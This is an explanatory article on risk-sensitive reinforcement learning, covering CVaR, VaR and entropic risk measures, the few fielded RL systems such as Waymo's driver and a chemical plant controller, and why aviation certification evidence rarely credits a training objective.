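# Why Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Is Rarely Used in Safety-Critical Systems

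## What is risk-sensitive reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Standard RL trains the system to maximise its average total reward. Risk-sensitive RL takes more than the average into account, and its risk-averse form, the one that matters for safety, gives extra weight to rare and very bad outcomes.

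The idea is more than fifty years old and has a large research literature, but it has few known uses in aircraft, road vehicles, industrial plants or medical devices. This seems puzzling, because a rare bad outcome does the most harm in these settings.

### Policies, returns and averages

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a drone, it might turn position and speed into motor commands. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is the return. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write the return of a task with H steps as

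R = r(x₁, a₁) + r(x₂, a₂) + … + r(x_H, a_H)

where x is the state of the system at each step and a is the action. Higher is better. (Much of the literature counts costs or losses instead, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.) R is a random quantity: wind, sensor noise and other people vary, so the same policy earns different returns on different days.

The classical, risk-neutral objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[R]. This objective is limited because it ignores everything about the distribution of outcomes except the mean (Wang and Chapman, 2021, *Risk-averse autonomous systems*).

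A policy that maximizes mean return can accept a small risk of a large loss. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The long route always returns +6. The short route returns +10, unless the robot crashes, in which case it returns −100. If the crash probability is p, the short route's mean return is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. At p = 0.02 the mean is 7.8, so a risk-neutral policy takes the short route, even though one trip in fifty ends in a crash on average. It keeps taking that route until p passes about 3.6%.

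The arithmetic is correct, and the short route does earn more on average if the robot makes thousands of low-stakes deliveries and −100 accurately reflects how bad a crash is. But a higher average is a weaker reason to choose that route if the robot makes only one trip, or if the −100 is someone's guess at how bad an injury would be.

Researchers have worried about what averages hide since the field began. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson replaced the expected reward with a certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker would accept in place of a gamble. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" criterion and that most RL researchers had not considered the problem. He proposed a learning algorithm for the minimax criterion, which picks the policy whose worst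 possible result is least bad. In the two-route example, minimax takes the long route for any p above zero, even one in a billion. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged that kind of criterion too restrictive for most purposes. Risk-averse methods fall between what Wang and Chapman call "a future of averages" and "a future of misfortune".

### Measuring the tail

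The tail is the rare, worst part of the distribution of returns. Like the mean, a risk measure summarizes the whole distribution as one number, but it puts more emphasis on the tail.

Value at risk (VaR), which banks have long used, is a quantile. For a risk level α between 0 and 1,

VaR_α(R) = the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α.

At α = 0.05, VaR is the 5% quantile, which marks the edge of the worst 5% of outcomes. On the short route with p = 0.02, this quantile is +10, because crashes make up only the worst 2% of outcomes. The short route therefore has a better VaR than the long one, and would even if the penalty for a crash were a million. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that VaR does not depend on how bad outcomes are beyond the chosen level. They add that this can be an advantage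 when nobody has a good model of the extreme tail.

The VaR of a group can also be worse than the sum of its members' VaRs. If three robots run the short route independently, their individual VaRs of +10 sum to +30. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, so the fleet's VaR is −80.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, repairs both defects. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

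CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(R) dγ.

For the short route at α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% that are crashes and another 3% that are ordinary successes. The average is (0.02 × −100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −34. Against a certain +6, the short route now looks terrible. Whenever α is at least p, the same calculation gives

CVaR_α = 10 − 110p/α,

and for any smaller α the whole tail is crashes and the CVaR is −100. At α = 1 the formula returns the ordinary mean, so the risk level works as a dial between the average and the worst case. With p = 0.02, the robot switches to the long route once α falls below 0.55. For the fleet of three, CVaR at 0.05 is about −83, which is better than three times −34. Pooling risks never makes them look worse than their sum, a property that belongs to what mathematicians call a coherent risk measure.

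Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but not for those with lumps of probability, like the robot's. Every outcome on the short route is at or below +10, so averaging them all gives 7.8, the plain mean. Sarykalin and colleagues give the correct rule, which is to split the lump at the boundary and count only the part inside the tail.

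Part of CVaR's appeal is computational. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed, for financial losses, that CVaR is the solution of a simple optimisation problem. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which concerns four-legged robots, states it for returns:

CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)] / α }.

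The best η is the VaR, which is 10 for the short route. The return falls 110 below that with probability 0.02, so the mean shortfall is 2.2, and the formula gives 10 − 2.2/0.05 = −34, as before. The formula uses only an ordinary expectation, which a program can estimate from samples without first finding the tail.

The entropic risk measure, or exponential utility, is the oldest of these measures in sequential decision problems and descends from Howard and Matheson's paper:

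EntRM_β(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

A negative β makes the entropic risk measure risk-averse, because the exponential then gives more weight to low returns. For small β, the measure is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises spread. On the short route with p = 0.02, β = −0.01 gives 6.07, slightly better than the long route's 6, while β = −0.02 gives 2.56. The robot therefore switches to the long route when β falls just below −0.01. Few people could say how much caution β = −0.01 represents, and the answer depends on the units. If returns are counted in cents instead of dollars, β must be divided by 100 to express the same caution. CVaR's α is easier to interpret because it is the fraction of worst cases being averaged.

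In exchange, the entropic measure is easier to optimise. Most RL algorithms rest on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long task into single steps by writing the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Marthe and colleagues report that, among the risk measures in common use, only the entropic one obeys an equation of this kind. The best policy for CVaR generally depends on how much reward the system has already collected as well as on its current state, which makes the problem much larger. (Applying CVaR afresh at every step avoids this, but optimises a different quantity.) Wang and Chapman compared the two measures on a simulated stormwater system with only two state variables. On 30 processor cores, with code not tuned for speed, the entropic version took 10 minutes to solve and the CVaR version took 136 hours. Practitioners nonetheless tend to prefer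 VaR and CVaR because these measures are interpretable, according to Marthe and colleagues.

### Where the quantiles come from

Both formulas for CVaR require the distribution of returns, which ordinary RL doesn't learn. Its value function estimates only the expected return from each situation. Distributional RL learns the whole distribution instead, often as a set of quantiles. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method and applies it to safety costs. A neural network estimates many quantiles, and training penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 5% quantile of a return, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is about 19 times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 5% of outcomes fall below it. The training targets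 combine the outcome of the latest step with the network's own estimates for the next situation. CVaR is then the average of the worst quantiles. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, a perfect network for the short route would estimate two at −100 and the rest at +10, so the lowest five would average −34.

Distributional RL is risk-averse only when a designer applies a risk measure. Without one, a system can learn the full distribution and still choose the action with the best mean. This can be worthwhile because modelling the distribution tends to improve predictions and performance. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* that methods built on value estimates usually apply the risk measure at run time, by reweighting the learned distribution before choosing an action. Their own method applies it during training. It ranks whole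 episodes by total reward and, in its pessimistic setting, gives the poor ones more weight when it updates the policy.

### Objectives and constraints

Risk-sensitive RL changes what the system maximises. Much work on safe RL instead keeps the average return as the objective and adds a constraint. The differences between kinds of constraint are easy to miss, but the later arguments about what a risk measure can reliably do all depend on them.

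*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) describes the expected-cost constraint as a common formulation. The designer defines a safety cost alongside the reward and requires its average over episodes to stay under a budget. If a crash does 100 units of damage and the budget is 3 per trip, the constraint permits the short route at p = 0.02, because the average damage is 2 units. It would equally permit a route on which the robot scraped a wall and did 2 units of damage on every trip. McCarthy and colleagues call the standard constraint risk-neutral because it too considers only an average.

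A chance constraint limits the probability of an unsafe outcome. Mestres and colleagues require the system to stay inside a safe set for the entire episode with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot, this limits p, and δ = 0.01 rules out the short route at p = 0.02. A chance constraint can be equivalent to a constraint on expected cost, for instance when the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but in general it is not. Suppose the cost counts time steps spent in an unsafe state. Keeping the expected count below δ guarantees that the probability of ever entering such a state is below δ. The converse is not true, because a policy might enter an unsafe state very rarely but stay there for a long time.

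A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. Sarykalin and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a bound on VaR, which also ignores how bad returns are beyond the chosen level. A bound on CVaR is stricter. If a policy's CVaR at level α is at least zero, then its return is negative with probability at most α, but the converse is false. The short route has a negative return only 2% of the time, well within a 5% limit, but its CVaR is −34.

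Finally, a hard constraint is a limit on states or actions that the system must never cross, whatever the reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes it as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where u is the control input, or action in RL terms. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) points out that this corresponds to a chance constraint with the probability of safety set to exactly 1. For the robot, it rules out the short route at any p above zero. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving, attitude limits in aerospace and voltage limits in power systems. Hard constraints require accurate models and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Designers often enforce them with a safety filter, a separate component that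 checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. Model-free RL, which learns without a model of the system's dynamics, provides no comparable guarantee on its own, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

The table gives each criterion's choice of route at two crash probabilities.

| Criterion | Choice at p = 0.02 | Choice at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
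| Highest mean return | Short (7.8 against 6) | Short (9.89 against 6) |
| Highest mean, expected damage at most 3 | Short (damage 2) | Short (damage 0.1) |
| Highest CVaR at α = 0.05 | Long (−34 against 6) | Short (7.8 against 6) |
| Highest mean, crash probability at most 0.01 | Long | Short |
| Highest mean, no possible crash | Long | Long |

The right-hand column shows that when crashes happen on fewer than about one trip in 550, a robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 goes back to the short route. It can do so because its objective penalises crashes more heavily but does not forbid them.

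### What counts as deployment

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Risk-sensitive RL counts as deployed in such a system when its developers used a risk measure to train or select the policy in service. "In service" means doing the system's actual job, which excludes simulator benchmarks and laboratory demonstrations. "Select" is meant broadly, and includes training ten policies in the ordinary way and keeping the one with the best CVaR, or applying a risk measure to the system's learned distribution while it runs.

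A policy that uses distributional RL and then maximises the mean does not count as risk-sensitive. Chance constraints are harder to classify. They are equivalent to VaR bounds, which is a reason to include them, but Wang and Chapman treat methods that work with the probability of harm as risk-neutral, because a probability is the expectation of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. It seems cleaner to record such cases separately as chance-constrained.

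A heavy crash penalty doesn't count as risk-sensitive reinforcement learning either, though it can produce the same behaviour. If the designer of the two-route robot changes the crash reward from −100 to −2,190, the short route's mean at p = 0.02 becomes −34, exactly its CVaR at α = 0.05 under the original rewards. In a problem with two outcomes, CVaR multiplies the loss from a crash by 1/α. In more complex problems, no fixed penalty reproduces the effect of CVaR in general, because the outcomes in the tail change as the policy changes. Still, a deployed policy trained without a risk measure may be quite cautious, and its developers may have seen no need for anything more.

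A safety-critical system can fall outside the definition because it has no learned policy or because its learned policy maximises the mean return. These two cases need different explanations. Markowitz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that high-stakes applications had not widely adopted deep RL, partly because it lacked safety assurances. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues still called missing formal guarantees a major obstacle to using RL in safety-critical settings. Both remarks are about RL in general, so they don't explain why developers who do deploy an RL policy would train it to maximise the mean return.

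## How often has it been deployed where failure is dangerous?

Few safety-critical systems run a policy trained with any kind of RL. Among those that do, there is no known public example of a developer using a risk measure to train or select the policy. The evidence that RL is rare in these systems is fairly good, though the situation has changed since 2024. The evidence about risk measures is weaker because it depends on what companies disclose.

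### Levels of real-world success

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades published work on a six-level scale. At level 0, researchers have tested a method only in simulation. Level 1 covers laboratory tests in limited conditions, and level 2 covers laboratory tests in diverse conditions. At level 3, the method has worked in confined real-world operation, and at level 4, in diverse and representative real-world operation. At level 5, a commercial product uses it.

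The grades are rough because Tang and colleagues had only the experiments that each paper reported, and many papers described a single real-world trial. They also acknowledge that their assessments can be subjective. The scale measures how mature a method is, not how much harm it could do. A robot vacuum cleaner and an airliner's autopilot would both be at level 5, so whether a system is safety-critical must be judged separately.

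Four-legged robots ranked near the top. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported building RL into robots for jobs such as industrial inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue. Urban driving ranked near the bottom, with RL limited to simulation or strictly confined field tests, and outdoor drone flight had few real-world successes. Most commercial wheeled robots still navigated with classical methods. Tang and colleagues attributed this to RL's lack of safety, interpretability and generalisation.

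Part of the difference is that four-legged robots are fairly stable, while two-legged robots and quadrotor drones are more likely to fail catastrophically when the controller makes an error. Cheap standard hardware also helped. RL therefore matured first on robots that can withstand mistakes, which safety-critical systems generally cannot.

The verdict on driving was out of date within about a year. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the company trains the Waymo Driver, the software that runs its driverless taxis. Part of the training is RL in a simulator, where the software is rewarded or penalised for its actions. By then the taxis had covered well over 100 million miles without a human driver and, by Waymo's count, had less than a tenth of the serious-injury crashes of human drivers. The total had passed 200 million miles by August 2026, according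 to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This is a level 5 deployment in a setting where failure can kill people. But Waymo also trains the software on human driving and on improved versions of the software's own poor manoeuvres, and it doesn't say how much each method contributes to the final behaviour.

Other fields have made less progress. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of scale to describe how far RL has progressed from prototype to product. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) still lists three obstacles to wide deployment of robots that learn directly in the physical world: dependence on frequent human corrections or large pretrained models, validation mostly on tabletop tasks, and complicated setups.

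Robot hands are similarly limited. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) places the first industrial deployments in semi-structured work such as electronics assembly and parcel sorting. Food-service operators typically want more than 95% reliability before committing to long-term use, but one food-assembly system reached 75% after 26 hours of training. In surgery, robots have autonomously completed steps of a gallbladder removal on eight specimens outside the body. This was a test rather than medical service, and the robots learned by imitating demonstrations, not through RL.

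### What fielded systems optimise

RL has also been deployed in industry and aviation. In 2022 the Japanese automation firm Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an RL algorithm called FKDPP control a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, a trial that Yokogawa (2022) said had reduced the burden on operators. The algorithm then ran a distillation column for almost a year, after which Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR, had officially adopted it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the algorithm remains in use and operates two valves. The process purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

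In the air, the best-known case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US defence research agency DARPA used in its Air Combat Evolution programme. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, DefenseScoop (2024) reports. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the result as the first in-air dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-piloted one. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. That account refers to machine learning and does not name RL, so the aircraft's place in this inventory is provisional. DARPA and the Air Force have since flown AI on standard F-16s, again as a test. (The collision-avoidance system ACAS X stays off the list because its designers computed its logic from a model and did not train it by trial and error.)

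Tang and colleagues also include a trial on public roads. Researchers trained a cruise-control policy to smooth traffic and installed it in 100 cars.

The table sets out what is public about the aims and safeguards of these five.

| System | Status | Stated objective | Source of caution | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial legged robots | In service | Unpublished; typical research rewards favour following speed commands | Penalties for collisions and energy use; varied training conditions | Whoever sends the commands |
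| ENEOS distillation column | In service | "Maximizing quality and energy savings" | Narrow authority (two valves) | Plant operators |
| Waymo Driver | In service | Unspecified rewards and penalties | Separate check on every planned path; safety review before release | No driver on board |
| X-62A | Flight tests | Unpublished | Collision-avoidance rules; defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones | Pilots on board |
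| Traffic-smoothing cruise control | Field test | Smoother traffic | Hand-set limits on the policy's commands | The car's driver |

Google's data centres are a possible sixth case, though an overheated server room is expensive and seldom puts lives at risk. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) briefly mentions the data centres' cooling as an example of control with many sensors and actuators. It adds that such plants are too complex to simulate properly, so a learning system has to work from the real plant's data.

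Only the Waymo Driver is clearly both in service and safety-critical. The distillation column probably qualifies as well, since butadiene is a flammable gas. Legged robots are borderline, because a fall mostly damages the robot. The X-62A and the cruise control were trials. A fuller search would surely find more examples, but RL is uncommon where failure is dangerous. The Waymo Driver is evidence against any explanation that implies such use is impossible, such as the claim that nobody could ever approve a learned policy.

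None of these systems is known to get its caution from a risk measure. The Debrief's *ACE Program* reports that the X-62A's safety norms included avoiding collisions with the ground and other aircraft. In Waymo's taxis, a separate onboard layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", although the layer also relies on AI, including RL techniques.

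### The closest risk-averse cases

Researchers have put risk-averse policies on real legged robots, the same kind of machine on which ordinary RL reached level 5. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, trained by combining distributional RL with a risk measure. An operator could make the policy risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking by changing a single parameter while the robot walked.

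They then commanded the robot to walk up steps of 27 and 41 centimetres, in 45 trials altogether. No policy could climb the 41 cm step. The neutral and risk-seeking policies tried and failed every time, while the risk-averse policy didn't attempt it in 86% of trials, as a designer would hope, and failed in the rest. On the 27 cm step, the risk-averse policy failed in 50% of trials and succeeded in 25%, while the risk-seeking policy failed in 38% and succeeded in 63%. With only seven or eight trials per policy on each step, these percentages are weak evidence, but they do show that a policy trained to be cautious can still fail more often than a bold one when it hesitantly attempts something that must be done decisively.

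*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* reports somewhat more extensive tests, with 15 trials per policy in each of three settings. On a ramp that the robot had not encountered in training, a policy with a CVaR constraint at α = 0.25 succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for a conventionally trained policy. Both succeeded in every trial on flat ground. The robot relied on fixed motion-capture cameras to measure its speed, so the experiment could not have been run outside the room where they were installed.

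Both studies belong at level 1 or perhaps level 2. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) pursues a similar aim by training directly on CVaR. The risks are sudden terrain changes, outside disturbances and uncertain loads. Its training also varies the simulator's conditions to help the policy transfer to a real robot.

Aviation research is further from deployment. In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) trained risk-averse policies to control a research aircraft's attitude, meaning its orientation in the air. The policies flew more safely but earned somewhat less reward. The work is level 0 because it took place entirely in a validated computer model of the aircraft. New algorithms also start at level 0. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) made training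 on the entropic risk measure more stable and tested the method on simulated control tasks.

Distributional RL has had more real-world use than risk-averse RL. Schneider and colleagues list applications in robotic grasping, robot football and the navigation of stratospheric balloons, but note that such methods commonly maximise the mean. The grasping work did apply risk measures, but in a laboratory.

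### The nine challenges

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind listed nine challenges for real-world RL. Risk sensitivity appears only in the sixth, which it shares with two other problems: reward functions may be "unspecified, multi-objective, or risk-sensitive". It matters because an algorithm for a factory has to work on every robot, not just on average. They suggest CVaR as one of eight measures for evaluating a policy, alongside others such as safety violations and the amount of data needed to reach acceptable performance.

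*Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021), an expanded version published two years later, changes the sixth item to "multi-objective or poorly specified reward functions" and drops the words "risk-sensitive" from the list. It still discusses CVaR as a possible way to balance a task against bad outcomes. The other eight items are learning from little data, delays, large numbers of possible states and actions, constraints, incomplete observations, fast responses, learning from old logs and explainability. Each of these affects RL whatever its objective, so together they help explain why RL is rare but do little to explain why the RL that is deployed is risk-neutral.

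The 2021 paper reports tests of two algorithms on simulated tasks under most of the nine challenges. Both algorithms learn a distribution of returns, which could be used to estimate tail risk, but the paper defines the goal as maximising the expected return, and its graphs of task performance mostly show averages. It also says that extending another distributional method to CVaR would be straightforward, so difficulty was apparently not the main reason these researchers left out a risk measure. Their choice suits a benchmark that compares standard algorithms, and it isn't evidence about products.

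A more pressing difficulty was knowing what to reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimise, and that much of the work of deployment goes into trading one goal against another. A risk measure doesn't remove that work, because it is calculated from the same reward and misses anything important that the reward omits.

### What companies don't publish

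The list of challenges and the laboratory studies come from researchers who publish, but companies run most of the deployed systems and have little reason to reveal their objectives. Sometimes it is unclear whether a system uses RL at all. Tang and colleagues found no public technical reports on whether RL was used in the advanced two-legged robots that Unitree and Boston Dynamics had demonstrated.

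Waymo has disclosed more than most companies, but its training objective is still unknown. Waymo could also apply a risk measure after training. It says that it combines several quantitative evaluation methods with expert judgement before deployment. Outsiders cannot rule out that one of those methods ranks candidate versions of the Waymo Driver by CVaR, in which case the system would count as risk-sensitive.

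Engineers can also build caution into the reward weights, as with the two-route robot's heavier crash penalty, and still maximise expected return. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for a weighted mixture of doing the task and obeying safety constraints. Putting more weight on the constraints quickly reduced violations, but too much ruined performance on the task. Schneider and colleagues tried to make a walking robot more or less cautious in a similar way, by changing how much reward it earned for following speed commands. This worked up to a point, but at the most cautious setting the reward for following commands fell to zero and the robot learned to stand still.

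The sample is also small, at six cases counting Google's cooling system. If a third of all fielded RL systems used a risk measure, a random sample of six would still include none of them about 9% of the time. These six were not chosen at random, and for most of them the objective is unknown, so they cannot be counted as risk-neutral.

The best evidence that risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is rarely deployed comes from legged robots. Schneider and colleagues state that the locomotion controllers deployed in 2023 did not model risk explicitly, and they were well placed to know because one of them, Marco Hutter, led the team that built the legged robot ANYmal. Nobody with comparable knowledge has said the same about driverless cars or chemical plants, so it is a reasonable inference from the lack of reports that those systems don't use risk measures either.

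## What evidence do certifiers ask for?

Companies can keep a training objective from the public, but an aircraft maker must show a regulator that its design is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Their approval process, called certification, explains much of why RL in general is rare in dangerous settings. Whether it also explains the lack of risk measures depends on what evidence regulators accept.

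### Severity classes and assurance levels

Engineers begin with the functions of the aircraft, such as controlling pitch or displaying altitude, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. Each such event is a failure condition, and the worse its effects, the rarer it must be. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces the chain of documents from EASA's specification for large aeroplanes (CS-25), to recommended practices for safety at aircraft and system level (ARP4754A and ARP4761), to standards for components, including DO-178C for software.

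The usual limits for large aeroplanes, with the software level that normally goes with each, are:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
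| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident records. Regulators estimated that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all catastrophic system failures combined is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, the limit for each is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

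Engineers can apply these limits to parts that wear out or break at random, because they have failure statistics for them. Software instead fails when circumstances trigger an error in its design, and nobody can dependably predict how often that will happen. DO-178C therefore doesn't require a failure probability for software. It requires more evidence at higher levels, with 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), the standard defines assurance as planned and systematic actions that give "adequate confidence and evidence" that a product or process satisfies its requirements.

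### Tracing software to requirements

Much of that evidence consists of traces. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that DO-178C requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Suppose an alarm must sound when the aircraft strays more than 200 feet from its selected altitude. A reviewer can start from that requirement and find the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise them. The reviewer can also start from any line and find the requirement behind it. A line without one might cause unintended behaviour, so the developer must justify or remove it.

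Neural networks don't fit this scheme. A short program multiplies the inputs by thousands or millions of learned weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap in the current certification process. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe a related problem with testing. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run. But every neuron in a network takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

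Both problems arise from the network itself, so they would be the same whether the developer had trained it on labelled photographs, average return or CVaR.

### Why a training objective is not enough

A certifier needs to know whether a policy meets a requirement. Knowing that the developer trained it to maximise CVaR doesn't establish this, because a policy can fail the requirement even when training works perfectly.

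A certifier might require that the delivery robot with two routes crash on no more than one trip in 1,000. If the short route's crash probability is 0.0015, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10 − 110 × 0.0015/0.05 = 6.7, which is higher than the long route's certain 6. A perfect CVaR-maximiser therefore takes the short route and violates the requirement. If the crash probability is 0.0005, a risk-neutral robot also takes the short route, and it meets the requirement without any risk measure. Training is also imperfect, so the certifier could not be sure that the policy maximises CVaR.

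A CVaR figure for the finished policy could in principle be evidence. A bound on CVaR limits how often the return can be negative, so if every failure makes the return negative, it also limits how often the policy can fail. But the developer would have to establish the figure by independent tests or analysis, whatever the training objective was, and the risk level α would have to be as small as the permitted probability of failure. The four-legged robot that climbed an unfamiliar ramp in the laboratory used α = 0.25, while a catastrophic failure condition would need something like 10⁻⁹.

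Under DO-178C, certifiers judge software largely by how people made it, but the required records, such as reviews and test results, connect the product to its requirements. Choosing a training objective is a design decision, like choosing an algorithm, and someone still has to check the result.

EASA allows some evidence about training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants who want credit for their training process must qualify the training environment, which means showing that its tools can be relied on for that purpose. EASA prefers that applicants depend on the training environment as little as possible. Its guidance concentrates on the finished model, which must stay fixed once in service. A developer could therefore seek credit for risk-averse training, but would also have to prove that the training reliably produces what it should.

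### Proof by testing

If nobody can trace a policy's weights to requirements, the obvious alternative is to run the policy for a long time and count its failures, which works well when failures are common but very badly when they are rare.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

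(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up. For 300 trials, that bound is about 1%. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant rate, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. Flying day and night, a single aircraft would need some 340,000 years to accumulate them, and 1,000 aircraft would need more than three centuries. If one failure occurred along the way, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developer then changed the software to fix it, the old hours would no longer straightforwardly count as evidence about the new version.

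Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether running several independently written programs and letting them vote would avoid the problem. Three programs that each failed once in 10,000 hours would extremely rarely fail at the same time if their failures were independent, but different programmers make similar mistakes, and demonstrating independence also takes an infeasible amount of testing.

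The targets for road vehicles are less extreme. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far. Even if Waymo's cars had driven their 200 million miles without a death, that would have shown only that their death rate was below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. Less severe crashes happen more often, so Waymo already has enough data to make comparisons for serious injuries.

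Simulators supply hours much more cheaply, but the resulting bound then applies to the simulator, and the developer must also argue that the real world behaves the same way. A risk-averse objective may well make a policy more likely to complete the required hours without a failure, but it does not reduce the number required, because the certifier's calculation uses only the trials and the failures.

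For these reasons EASA doesn't rely on testing alone. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's guidance requires bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the system is approved to work. No finite set of tests can establish correctness over so many possible inputs, so researchers have tried to prove properties of networks mathematically. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small networks designed for collision avoidance. Such proofs are based on the network's weights, so they can be used whatever objective the network was trained on.

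### Where aviation rules leave RL

EASA writes general guidance on machine learning first, while the FAA starts with individual applications and works out acceptable evidence for each. In one early case described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a compact neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. The network's software level is D, and the pilot makes the decision.

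EASA's central concept is learning assurance, which extends the older methods to the data and the training process. EASA developed it partly through a project with the company Daedalean on detecting runways in camera images. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the project's reports concentrated on supervised learning, which uses examples with correct answers attached, and unsupervised learning, which uses examples without them. The reports left RL for later.

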